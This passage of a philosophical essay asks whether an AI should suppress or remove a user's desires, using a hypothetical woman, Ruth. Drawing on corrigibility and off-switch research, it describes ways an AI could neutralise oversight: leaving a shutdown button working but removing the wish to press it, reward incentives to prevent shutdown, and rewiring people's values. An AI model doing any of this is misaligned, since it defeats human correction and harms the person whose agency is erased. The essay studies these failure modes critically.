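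Gollier and colleagues prove their condition for one family of utility functions, for small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes. Narain and colleagues reply that the condition is sufficient for restraint but not necessary, so a society that doesn't meet it might still have reason to hold back. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich derive a general condition and find that the effect of future information is ambiguous except in certain models, including all the classical ones.

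The same difficulty could arise for Ruth if the AI suppressed her ambition month by month. Suppose each month of suppression makes it slightly more likely that the ambition will never come back, and the AI expects to learn next year how large this effect is. An extra month this year might then be easier to justify, because the AI can use what it learns to decide how many months to suppress the ambition next year. So it should not assume that expecting to learn more is a reason to suppress the ambition less now. It has to work out how the extra month would affect Ruth's prospects under each possible finding.

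### A precautionary rule that forbids every option

Anyone who distrusts these calculations might prefer to give the AI a simple rule. A well-known candidate is the precautionary principle, which appears in international environmental agreements. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stricter rule would forbid the AI from doing anything that might cause Ruth serious and irreversible harm.

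Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that such principles can forbid the very measures they require, because every option may cause irreversible harm. A country that burns less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear power stations, which carry their own irreversible risks. For Ruth, the strict rule excludes removing the ambition, which might destroy what matters most to her, and suppressing it, which might be permanent. It also excludes helping her get into a chorus, since she might give up a secure job and end up craving solos, and leaving her alone, since she could lose the rest of her forties to envy.

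Someone could defend the rule by counting only the harms that the AI causes by acting, so that leaving Ruth alone is always permissible. Many people do think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. But Ruth has asked this AI for help, so it is hardly a bystander. A doctor who withheld a safe treatment from her patient could not defend herself by saying that the disease did the damage.

It is better to define "irreversible" more exactly. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. He thinks environmentalists usually have one of two narrower meanings in mind. The first, which is the economists' concern, is the loss of flexibility that people will want when they know more. The second is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive that has no real substitute, such as a species or a wild river. An artificial watercourse would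 not replace the river, even if it carried the same amount of water.

If irreversible harm means lost flexibility, the rule no longer excludes every option. Another bad April is a real harm, but it usually leaves the AI's options open, whereas removing the ambition does not. If irreversible harm means the loss of something irreplaceable, the rule helps less. Ruth's ambition has shaped her whole adult life, and taking up watercolours would not replace it, but her forties are irreplaceable too. Sunstein emphasises that irreplaceable things are not infinitely valuable and that people constantly trade them for other things. He therefore offers this second meaning as a way of thinking about losses, and it does not favour any particular policy.

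American courts have faced the same problem in environmental cases. Some federal appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and that they should stop projects that broke environmental law, unless stopping them would itself cause irreparable damage. For instance, blocking a logging road might keep foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. In the 1980s, the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides, though it said the balance would usually favour protecting the environment when damage was likely. An AI could likewise weigh the harms on both sides when deciding whether to permanently remove a desire, strongly expecting the balance to be against removal but not ruling it out.

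Sunstein cautions that the burden of preserving flexibility may fall on the people least able to bear it. If the AI waits, Ruth goes through more bad Aprils while it gathers information. This would be especially hard to justify if the AI were waiting partly to learn things that would help its other users.

Flexibility is also not always desirable. People sometimes go to some trouble to get rid of it, as when a country adopts a constitution that limits what later governments can do. Ruth might find it exhausting to decide every spring whether to go on wanting to sing. Keeping the question open would then burden her, even if it gave the AI a chance to learn.

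### Would anyone give Ruth's ambition to someone else?

People may also favour caution for a worse reason, which is that they prefer things to stay as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a study in which Californian electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service, and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's. It seems unlikely that both groups already happened to have the service that suited them.

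Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease a quantity should explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, because it would be a coincidence if the present amount were the best one.

Few people would want the AI to strengthen Ruth's ambition. If weakening it would be bad too, then a receptionist who has failed more than twenty auditions has exactly the right amount of ambition, which seems odd. It seems odder if we imagine giving the ambition to someone else. Suppose that Dawn, who works at the next desk, has a voice like Ruth's, sings in the car and has never wanted more. The AI could give her Ruth's ambition along with Ruth's prospects. Almost nobody would think this a kindness, so we need to explain why the ambition is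 worth keeping in Ruth.

This comparison extends Bostrom and Ord's test, which concerns a single quantity that could go up or down. Anyone who opposes both changes is favoring what each woman already has, as the electricity customers favored what they had, and should be able to give a reason. The reason may be that each woman has the amount of ambition that suits her.

Part of the explanation could be that change itself is difficult or expensive. The metric system may be better than the American one, but switching would be so expensive that the United States may be right not to do it. Ruth has built her evenings, her friendships and a trained voice around singing, and she would have to reorganise her life without it. Bostrom and Ord reply that people go through the transition only once, while the benefits continue. A difficult first winter would matter little over forty years.

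Ruth also loves opera already, and Dawn does not. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational, and that a conservative attitude towards existing things of value may justify it. Someone can have good reason to repair an old church and no reason to build a copy of it. Similarly, one could protect Ruth's ambition without wanting more people to have it. This is a good explanation if the ambition has value, but it won't persuade defenders of the craving account, who deny that it does.

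Consent is a more complete explanation. Bostrom and Ord ask only whether a change would have good consequences, and they leave open whether there are moral constraints on bringing it about. Neither woman has agreed to a change, so someone who thinks that each woman's existing desires should decide can oppose both changes without claiming that either woman has the ideal amount of ambition. But this explanation no longer applies if Ruth asks the AI to remove her ambition, and refusing her could then block a change that is legitimately her own.

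Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, meant to account for transition costs and risk. They imagine a chemical in the water supply that slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before the contamination. Nobody would want to poison the water to prevent that gain. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the treatment would have been good even without the chemical.

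Suppose, similarly, that a migraine drug intensifies Ruth's longing to sing, and the AI permanently weakens that longing by the same amount. Five years later she stops taking the drug, and the longing falls well below its original strength. Anyone who thinks the AI should not then strengthen it has some reason to think that weakening it would have been good in the first place.

However, the test is less reliable for desires than for intelligence. By then Ruth would care less about opera, so she would probably say she didn't want the longing back. That answer would be weak evidence, for the reasons Harman gives about being glad afterwards. To answer for her, other people would have to decide whether the ambition was worth having, which is what the test was supposed to help them decide.

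The test is even less conclusive about removing all of Ruth's desires. Bostrom and Ord note that it gives less definite results for very large changes, because a wider range is more likely to include the best value. The best number of desires for Ruth could plausibly lie between none and twice as many as she has, so someone who opposes both extremes need not be biased.

The test can expose people who oppose removal only because they are used to Ruth as she is. It does not refute the argument for caution, which does not depend on her present state being the best one. Someone who favors caution can accept that Ruth would probably be better off without the ambition and still value her present state, because the AI can move her from it to any of the other states.

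### Whether the two accounts share a scale

The break-even figures assume that relieving Ruth of a craving and taking away an ambition that has authority can be measured in the same units. The example put them at +10 and −10, but neither account gives a reason to think they are the same size. A defender of the craving account can compare Ruth's envy with a toothache, and a defender of the authority account can compare losing her ambition with losing her job. Each comparison is made within one account, so neither shows how the envy on one account compares with the lost ambition on the other.

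The case for caution needs only a rough comparison of what the person could lose and gain. Suppose the AI gives the craving account a credence of 0.6 and the authority account 0.4, and waiting a year would reveal which is true. If ten years count, waiting is better as long as the yearly loss on the authority account is more than 0.15 times the yearly gain on the craving account. If only two years count, the loss must be more than 0.75 times the gain. So anyone who thinks losing a life's ambition matters at least a sixth as much as escaping its misery can accept the case for caution over ten years.

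But an extreme exchange rate can settle the matter by itself, so whoever chooses the rate in effect makes the decision. If the loss were a hundred times the gain, the AI should remove the ambition immediately only if it thought the craving account more than a thousand times as likely as the authority account. If the loss were a hundredth of the gain, it should do so even if it thought the authority account nine times as likely.

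An AI can avoid choosing a rate by measuring each loss as a share of what is at stake on the relevant account. On the craving account, an AI that waits one year out of ten gives up a tenth of the good that removal could do. On the authority account, an AI that removes the ambition immediately gives up everything at stake. If the AI weights these shares by its credences, the break-even credence is again *T*/(*T* + 1). The original +10 and −10 therefore give the two accounts equal weight before the AI factors in its credences.

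That is only a convention, though it sounds fair, and it can give badly wrong results. It would give the accounts equal influence even if Ruth were in agony on one and about to lose a passing whim on the other.

The AI could instead refuse to compare the accounts and act on whichever it found more credible. At a credence of 0.6 in the craving account, it would remove Ruth's ambition today, because if that account is right, waiting only prolongs her suffering. At 0.49, it would leave the ambition alone. It is hard to accept that such a small change in credence should decide whether Ruth loses her ambition for good. This approach also leaves no case for caution, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the AI has chosen the wrong account. The case for caution therefore requires at least a rough comparison between the accounts.

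The AI could make that comparison easier by looking for options that do well on both accounts. Suppression that the AI can reverse is clearly better than removal on the authority account, and nearly as good on the craving account if it relieves Ruth equally well. The AI still has to judge whether the risk of the ambition returning at a bad time matters less than losing it permanently, but that is easier than weighing the whole ambition against all the misery it causes.

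Deciding whether to remove all of Ruth's desires requires even less comparison, because most of the accounts, including the Buddhist ones, count against doing so. Antifrustrationism is the main exception, but an AI would have to give it a great deal of weight before favouring total removal.

Ruth may be the best person to make the comparison when only her ambition is at stake. Sunstein observes that people trade off very different goods without supposing they are all the same kind of thing. They will give up only so much to save a species or keep a friendship. Ruth has lived with both the longing and the misery, and she could say how she would trade one against the other. Her answer would not show which account is true, but the AI would not have to invent the trade-off for her.

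Her answer may well differ between April and October, so the AI could ask her in both months and check whether the difference affects its decision. If even in April she thinks losing the ambition would be half as bad as the relief would be good, the break-even credence over ten years is 0.83, so an AI with a credence of 0.6 should still wait.

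## How AI designs for accepting correction handle the removal of desires

An AI might wait because its credence in the craving account is 0.6, but that credence could be wrong. Designers who did not want Ruth's ambition to depend on the AI's calculation could build the AI to accept correction, so that somebody could stop it when it went wrong. Researchers who work on such designs have mostly worried that an AI would prevent people from switching it off, but an AI can remove a person's desires without interfering with the off switch.

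### A working button that nobody wants to press

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible AI. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new AI it builds must be corrigible too.

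Suppose the AI removes all of Ruth's desires and puts a red button on her kitchen table. The AI would shut down at once if she pressed the button, and it would mend the wiring if a mouse chewed through it. Ruth can reach the button and knows what it does, but she has no wish to press it. The AI has preserved her ability to correct it and removed her motive. It may not even have broken the rule against manipulation, since it told her nothing false and did not persuade her of anything. In any case, the four requirements protect the programmers, and Ruth is a user. The programmers still have their own desires and could shut the AI down, but first they would have to find out about Ruth. (Shutting it down in June would also not give her back what it deleted in May.)

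Soares and colleagues study a simpler version of the problem mathematically. Their AI pursues its normal goal until someone presses the shutdown button, and then gets a fixed reward for shutting down. They want the AI to shut down when the button is pressed, to have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, to build only AIs that also shut down when it is pressed, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal. They prove that if the reward is too low, the AI will accept a loss to make a press less likely, and if it is too high, the AI will accept a loss to make a press more likely.

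For example, suppose the AI gets a reward of 10 for normal work and 4 for shutting down, and Ruth is as likely to press the button as not. If the AI leaves her alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If removing all her desires reduces its reward by 1 but ensures that she never presses the button, it expects 9, so it removes them. Raising the shutdown reward to 10 would remove this incentive, because the AI would then expect 10 if it left her alone and 9 if it removed her desires. But an AI with that reward is indifferent to whether Ruth presses the button. If its normal goal included relieving her misery, it might remove her desires for that reason, and it would give no weight to losing the one person likely to stop it.

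Soares and colleagues reject two simple fixes. One is to penalise the AI for deception and manipulation. They expect that such an AI would look for ways of influencing people that the definitions of those terms didn't cover. Deleting a desire could easily be one of them. The other is to make the AI uncertain about its goal. They imagine an AI that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction and find out what satisfies them. Its programmers assume that they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. Instead, the AI investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people better, and resists being turned off. The drugs would presumably also end the dissatisfaction that the programmers were relying on to correct it.

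Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target for safety than specifying everything people value. This neutrality is an advantage when people disagree about what an AI should do but agree that they want to be able to stop it. Corrigibility is less neutral in Ruth's case, because someone who accepts an authority account will say that the AI disabled her as an overseer, while someone who accepts a craving account may say that it cured her.

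### When an AI gains by asking

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to give an AI a positive reason to leave its switch alone. A robot has a plan that is worth *U* to a person, but it does not know what *U* is. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or tell her the plan and let her decide. A rational person will let it continue if *U* is positive and switch it off if *U* is negative, so asking her is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without asking, the robot can expect only max(E[*U*], 0). Its gain from asking is therefore

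E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This is the same gain that the economists' planner gets from learning before she develops her land, so it is never negative. Unlike the planner, the robot learns from a person's decision.

The size of the gain depends on how the person decides. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to Ruth with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking then has an expected value of 2.

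| How Ruth responds when the AI asks | Value of asking | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the plan exactly when it is good for her | 6 | 4 |
| Makes the right choice three times in four | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Refuses nine times in ten, whether or not it is good for her | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Never refuses | 2 | 0 |

After total removal, Ruth would never refuse a plan, whatever it was worth to her, so the AI would gain nothing by asking before it sold her piano. If the sale had only a 0.4 chance of being good for her, asking would be worth −2, and the AI would do better to drop the plan. Total removal would leave Ruth's choices with no connection to *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a person in this position is just another part of the robot's environment, and the robot has no reason to prefer asking her.

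An AI might have no reason to ask Ruth for permission even before it removed a desire. If, as before, she refuses nine times in ten whichever account is true, asking is worth less than acting without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. Someone who accepts a craving account may think that Ruth can judge her ambition no better than the toddler can judge the driving.

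Their general formula shows why the game cannot settle this. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from asking is

*σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *π* is the probability that the person allows the plan, and E[*π*′] measures how quickly that probability rises as the plan gets better for her. Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her refusals are unrelated to *U*, the first term is zero and asking her can only lose value, as it does in Ruth's case (2 × 0.9 = 1.8). So the robot defers only if it is uncertain what is good for her and believes that her choices are a good enough guide to it. If her existing desires should determine whether the plan goes ahead, the AI must obey her refusal even when neither condition holds, so its designers would have to add obedience as a separate rule.

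Making the AI extremely unsure of itself would not achieve the same result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but an underconfident one is ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution, which it describes as unrealistic in most cases. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs about the plan and about human irrationality, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics.

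The game also covers a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. An AI could similarly remove Ruth's desires so that she did not interrupt, and then study the question. A longer series of decisions might give it a reason not to. If it expected to gain 4 from consulting her in each of ten later decisions, it would lose 40 by removing all her desires. But this protects her only as long as the AI thinks it still has something to learn from her.

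Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Their formal version, shutdown instructability, requires that the AI obey, that the person be vigilant (roughly, that she give the order to shut down when she should), and that shutting down be safe. An AI that waited obediently for an order from a woman who wanted nothing would seem to fail to meet these requirements.

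However, *Human Control* defines vigilance in terms of the person's true utility function. If the craving account is right about Ruth's utility function, she may have nothing to correct, and her silence would count as vigilant. An AI that does not know which account is right cannot tell whether she is vigilant. Carey and Everitt also offer shutdown alignment as an alternative that requires less human oversight. That would be useful if Ruth had stopped overseeing anything, but they find that it does less to preserve people's autonomy.

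### Eight ways to judge a changing person

Carroll and colleagues drop the off-switch game's assumption that what is good for a person stays the same. In their model, a person moves between cognitive states, which include her preferences, beliefs and moods, and each state has its own reward function. Each function can rate any step of her life, including steps she spends in a different state. The reward function Ruth has while she still has her desires can therefore rate a life without them. The AI needs a rule for which ratings to count, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules.

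Suppose the AI could permanently remove all of Ruth's desires, and that the period in question has 20 steps. With her desires, Ruth rates each step lived with them −1, because she is rather unhappy, and each step lived without them −10. Without desires, she rates everything 0. The step in which the removal happens counts as lived without them. (The model has no direct way to rate a change of desires, so this example treats having them as a fact about her circumstances.)

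| Rule | Whose ratings count | Leave her alone | Remove at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth as she is at each step | −20 | −10 |
| Final reward | Ruth as she is at the end | −20 | 0 |
| Initial reward | Ruth as she was at the start | −20 | −200 |
| Natural-shifts reward | Ruth as she would have been on the inaction baseline | −20 | −200 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth as she is at each step, provided her desires develop as they would have anyway | −20 | breaks the condition |
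| Myopic reward | Ruth as she is now, for the current step only | −1 | −10 |
| Privileged reward | A standard that the designers choose | depends on the standard | depends on the standard |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every Ruth she could become, each with a veto | −20 and 0 | −200 and 0 |

Real-time reward favours removal because Ruth objects only at the first step, which she rates −10. For the other nineteen steps, she no longer minds. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a person's average rating after a permanent change would eventually be higher than in any life without it, real-time reward favours the change once the AI plans far enough ahead. In this example, that means more than ten steps.

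Under the same rule, the AI would leave a satisfied person alone. If Ruth rated each step with her desires +1, leaving her alone would score 20 and removal would still score −10. The people at risk are those whose lives are going badly by their own standards, and the further ahead the AI plans, the less unhappy someone has to be for removal to score higher. Over 20 steps, removal scores higher for anyone whose average rating is below −0.5, and over 200 steps, for anyone below −0.05.

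Even a satisfied person would not be safe from an AI that could replace her desires. If the AI could give Ruth new desires that led her to rate each step +5, the total would be −10 + 19 × 5 = 85. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, expected something similar from a very powerful AI whose goal was to maximise desire satisfaction. Because people's desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's, it might be easier for the AI to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground than to build a utopia that suited them. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning about an AI that fulfils our values by changing them.

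The result also depends heavily on the zeros. A woman without desires would probably give her life no rating rather than a 0, so a programmer would have to decide what the AI should record. If it recorded −1, removal would score −29 and the AI would not remove her desires.

Carroll and colleagues describe a related fault in real-time reward. They imagine a person who always prefers that the AI not influence her. In one state she rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and in another she rates inaction 25 and influence 20. An AI that maximises real-time reward will influence her anyway, to keep her in the state where her ratings are higher.

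Ruth could try to protect herself by rating the loss of her desires −1,000. Carroll and colleagues object to a similar proposal because a person's other self could exaggerate in return, and the exaggeration would never end. A Ruth without desires would not bother to exaggerate, so the tactic would work for her, but her future would then depend on how large a number she chose.

Final reward favours removal even more strongly. Because only Ruth's final self gives ratings, the AI could leave her miserable for nineteen steps, remove her desires in the last one and still score 0. Carroll and colleagues think this rule resembles how chatbots are usually trained on human feedback, with people comparing responses after reading them. On another interpretation, that training resembles myopic reward. Click-maximising recommenders, like the one that converted Bob, come close to real-time reward. These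 comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, but it is worrying that the two rules that favour removal are the ones closest to some existing methods.

The rules that keep the AI from removing Ruth's desires also have weaknesses. An AI that began to apply initial reward only after someone had removed her desires would treat their absence as her starting point and have no reason to restore them. Constrained real-time reward would stop the AI from telling her about the amateur choir if that might change what she wanted. Myopic reward protects her only because the removal takes effect in the first step of the example. If it took effect one step later, the first step would be worth −1 whether or not the AI removed her desires, so the myopic AI would have no reason not to remove them.

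Under privileged reward, the answer depends on which reward the designers choose. If they choose the ratings Ruth gives while she has her desires, removing the desires scores worse, at −200 against −20 for leaving them in place. If they choose a craving account, which counts each step with the desires as −1 and each step without them as 0, removal scores better, at 0 against −20.

### A veto that permanent removal can end

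Under the unambiguous-desirability rule, the AI may follow a plan only if every version of Ruth she could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the plans that pass, the AI chooses one that no other passing plan improves on for one version without being worse for another. Removal fails because Ruth with her desires rates it −200 and inaction −20. Defenders of the craving account can fairly object that selves without desires never veto anything, so giving every self a veto leaves the decision to the selves with desires. The rule is also so cautious that it often permits only inaction.

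The protection might fail after a mistake. Suppose someone accidentally and permanently removes all of Ruth's desires, and the AI then makes a new plan. In the basic model, only selves that Ruth could still become get a veto. The only one left has no desires and rates everything 0, so every plan passes, including one that leaves her lying in the sun.

If the removal were reversible, Ruth could still become a person with desires, and the AI would count that person's ratings. Over the next 20 steps, the Ruth with desires would rate getting them back −20 and staying without them −200. The Ruth without desires would rate both 0. Restoration would therefore pass and inaction would not be good enough, so the AI would have to restore her desires. She would not have to ask, because the AI would be counting the ratings of someone who does not currently exist.

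Carroll and colleagues mention that designers could also give a veto to selves that a person can no longer become. If Ruth's self from before the accident had a veto, the AI would have to treat her afterwards in ways that her old self would accept, even though nobody could bring that self back. The AI would need a good record of what she used to want, and somebody would have to think to preserve that record before it disappeared.

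Designers could not avoid these choices by finding a better formula for the same ratings. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has energy, she approves of the nudges, even for times when she will be tired. Mathematically, this is the same case as the recommender that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A formula that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike, although many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. The ratings in Ruth's example could likewise describe a woman who is about to lose everything she cares about or a woman whose craving makes her dread the cure.

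### Keeping every ability and wanting nothing

Other safeguards limit how much an AI changes the world or how much power it takes from people. They would protect Ruth from an AI that locked her in the house. They may or may not protect her from an AI that left the door open and removed her wish to go out, depending on what they measure.

*Human Control* mentions attainable utility preservation, a method Turner and colleagues published in 2020, as a way to favour small or reversible effects without knowing exactly what a person values. Designers give the AI a set of extra goals and penalize it whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also penalizes acquiring power.

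The method measures the AI's abilities, not Ruth's. Suppose the extra goals are to keep her flat warm, sort her post and book her train tickets, and the AI could achieve each to a level of 10. It could still do so after removing her desires, so it would receive no penalty. If a fourth goal were for Ruth to go to an audition because she wants to, permanently removing her desires would reduce the AI's ability to achieve it from 10 to 0, an average change of 2.5 across the four goals. The method can therefore penalize the removal, but only if some of the extra goals depend on what Ruth wants.

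Empowerment measures how strongly a person's actions can affect what happens next. Researchers usually express it as the mutual information between her actions and their outcomes, which is how much someone could learn about her actions from the outcomes. Suppose Ruth can do four things on a Sunday, each with a different and certain result. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The standard measure is calculated for the mix of actions that would give her the most influence, whether or not she would choose it. Her empowerment would therefore still be 2 bits after all her desires were removed, even if she then spent every Sunday in a chair.

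A measure based on what she actually does would fall to zero, since she would always do the same thing. But it would also be zero for a contented woman who visits her sister every Sunday. An AI that maximised it might try to make both women less predictable, which would help neither of them.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a broader measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They want AI to increase people's long-term power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide variety of possible goals. Their measure allows for people's limited rationality and gives extra weight to those with little power. Because it covers goals a person might have, not only those she has, giving her easier goals does not increase her measured power. For the same reason, leaving her with no goals reduces it little. If Ruth no longer wanted to go to an audition but could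 get there if she did, that possibility would still count as part of her power.

The measure might fall somewhat if the AI predicted that losing her desires would damage Ruth's abilities. Her voice would deteriorate without practice, and she might lose her job. The AI could prevent much of this by reminding her to practise and driving her to work. She would then keep nearly all her power, though she would never use it for purposes of her own.

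Of these designs, Kanwal and Tran's comes closest to measuring the loss of desires directly. Their bounded-influence constraint limits how far a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy can be from her expected preferences under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. It limits both the distance at each step and the sum of those distances over time.

Suppose Ruth's desire to sing has a strength of 10 and her other desires have a combined strength of 20. The distance is the total change in strength, and its limit is 12 at any step and 50 for the sum over 20 steps. Suppose also that her desires would otherwise have stayed the same.

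| What the AI does | Distance at each affected step | Sum over 20 steps | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses the ambition for five steps | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| Removes the ambition at the start | 10 | 200 | No |
| Suppresses all her desires for one step | 30 | 30 | No |
| Removes all her desires at the start | 30 | 600 | No |

With these limits, the constraint allows an AI to pause Ruth's ambition but not to remove it permanently, and it forbids suppressing everything she wants, even briefly. As written, the limit at each step applies to her distance from the baseline, not from the previous step, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. An AI therefore could not escape it by removing all her desires very slowly.

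The constraint can miss serious changes because it compares averages. Suppose the AI tossed a coin to decide whether to remove Ruth's ambition or double its strength to 20. The expected strength of her ambition would still be 10, so the measured distance would be zero, even though both outcomes would be serious changes. Designers could fix this by measuring the distance in each possible outcome and then averaging those distances.

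Designers would also have to decide whether the AI keeps its original baseline after a mistake. If it did, restoring Ruth's desires would reduce her distance from that baseline. If it set a new baseline after removing all her desires, doing nothing would mean leaving her without them, and restoring them all would count as a change of 30. That is well above the limit, so a safeguard against influence would stop the AI from repairing the damage.

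As written, the constraint makes no exception for consent, so it could stop the AI from removing Ruth's ambition even if she asked it to after careful thought. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, because an AI may then have to intervene to preserve her agency. Defenders of the craving account would count Ruth's ambition among these cases.

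Two of their other constraints would not prevent the removal of all desires. One limits conflict among a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values, and a person with none of these has no such conflict. The other requires that a person's factual errors not increase, and Ruth could lose all her desires without gaining a false belief.

### What developers' published rules cover

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. Both documents cover systems that talk to people and operate computers. Neither contains a rule about directly deleting a desire, but their general rules are relevant to Ruth's case.

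Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to consider how reversible a possible harm would be. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and good arguments, and should suspect that something has gone wrong if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. It also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI.

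The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, whether through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. It also tells them to limit side effects and favour actions they can easily reverse when they act on a user's behalf.

An AI that secretly removed Ruth's ambition would violate the spirit of both documents, since it would give her no evidence or argument and would hide what it had done. If she asked for the removal, and the AI had not talked her into asking, the rules about irreversible actions would matter more than those about manipulation. Under those rules, the AI would confirm that she meant what she said, and would choose a month's suppression over permanent removal if it might relieve her equally well.

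That confirmation would come while Ruth still had her desires and could refuse. Confirming each later step would add very little after a total removal. The constitution accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection. An AI that applied this test to removing all of Ruth's desires would also have to ask what she would endorse before the removal.
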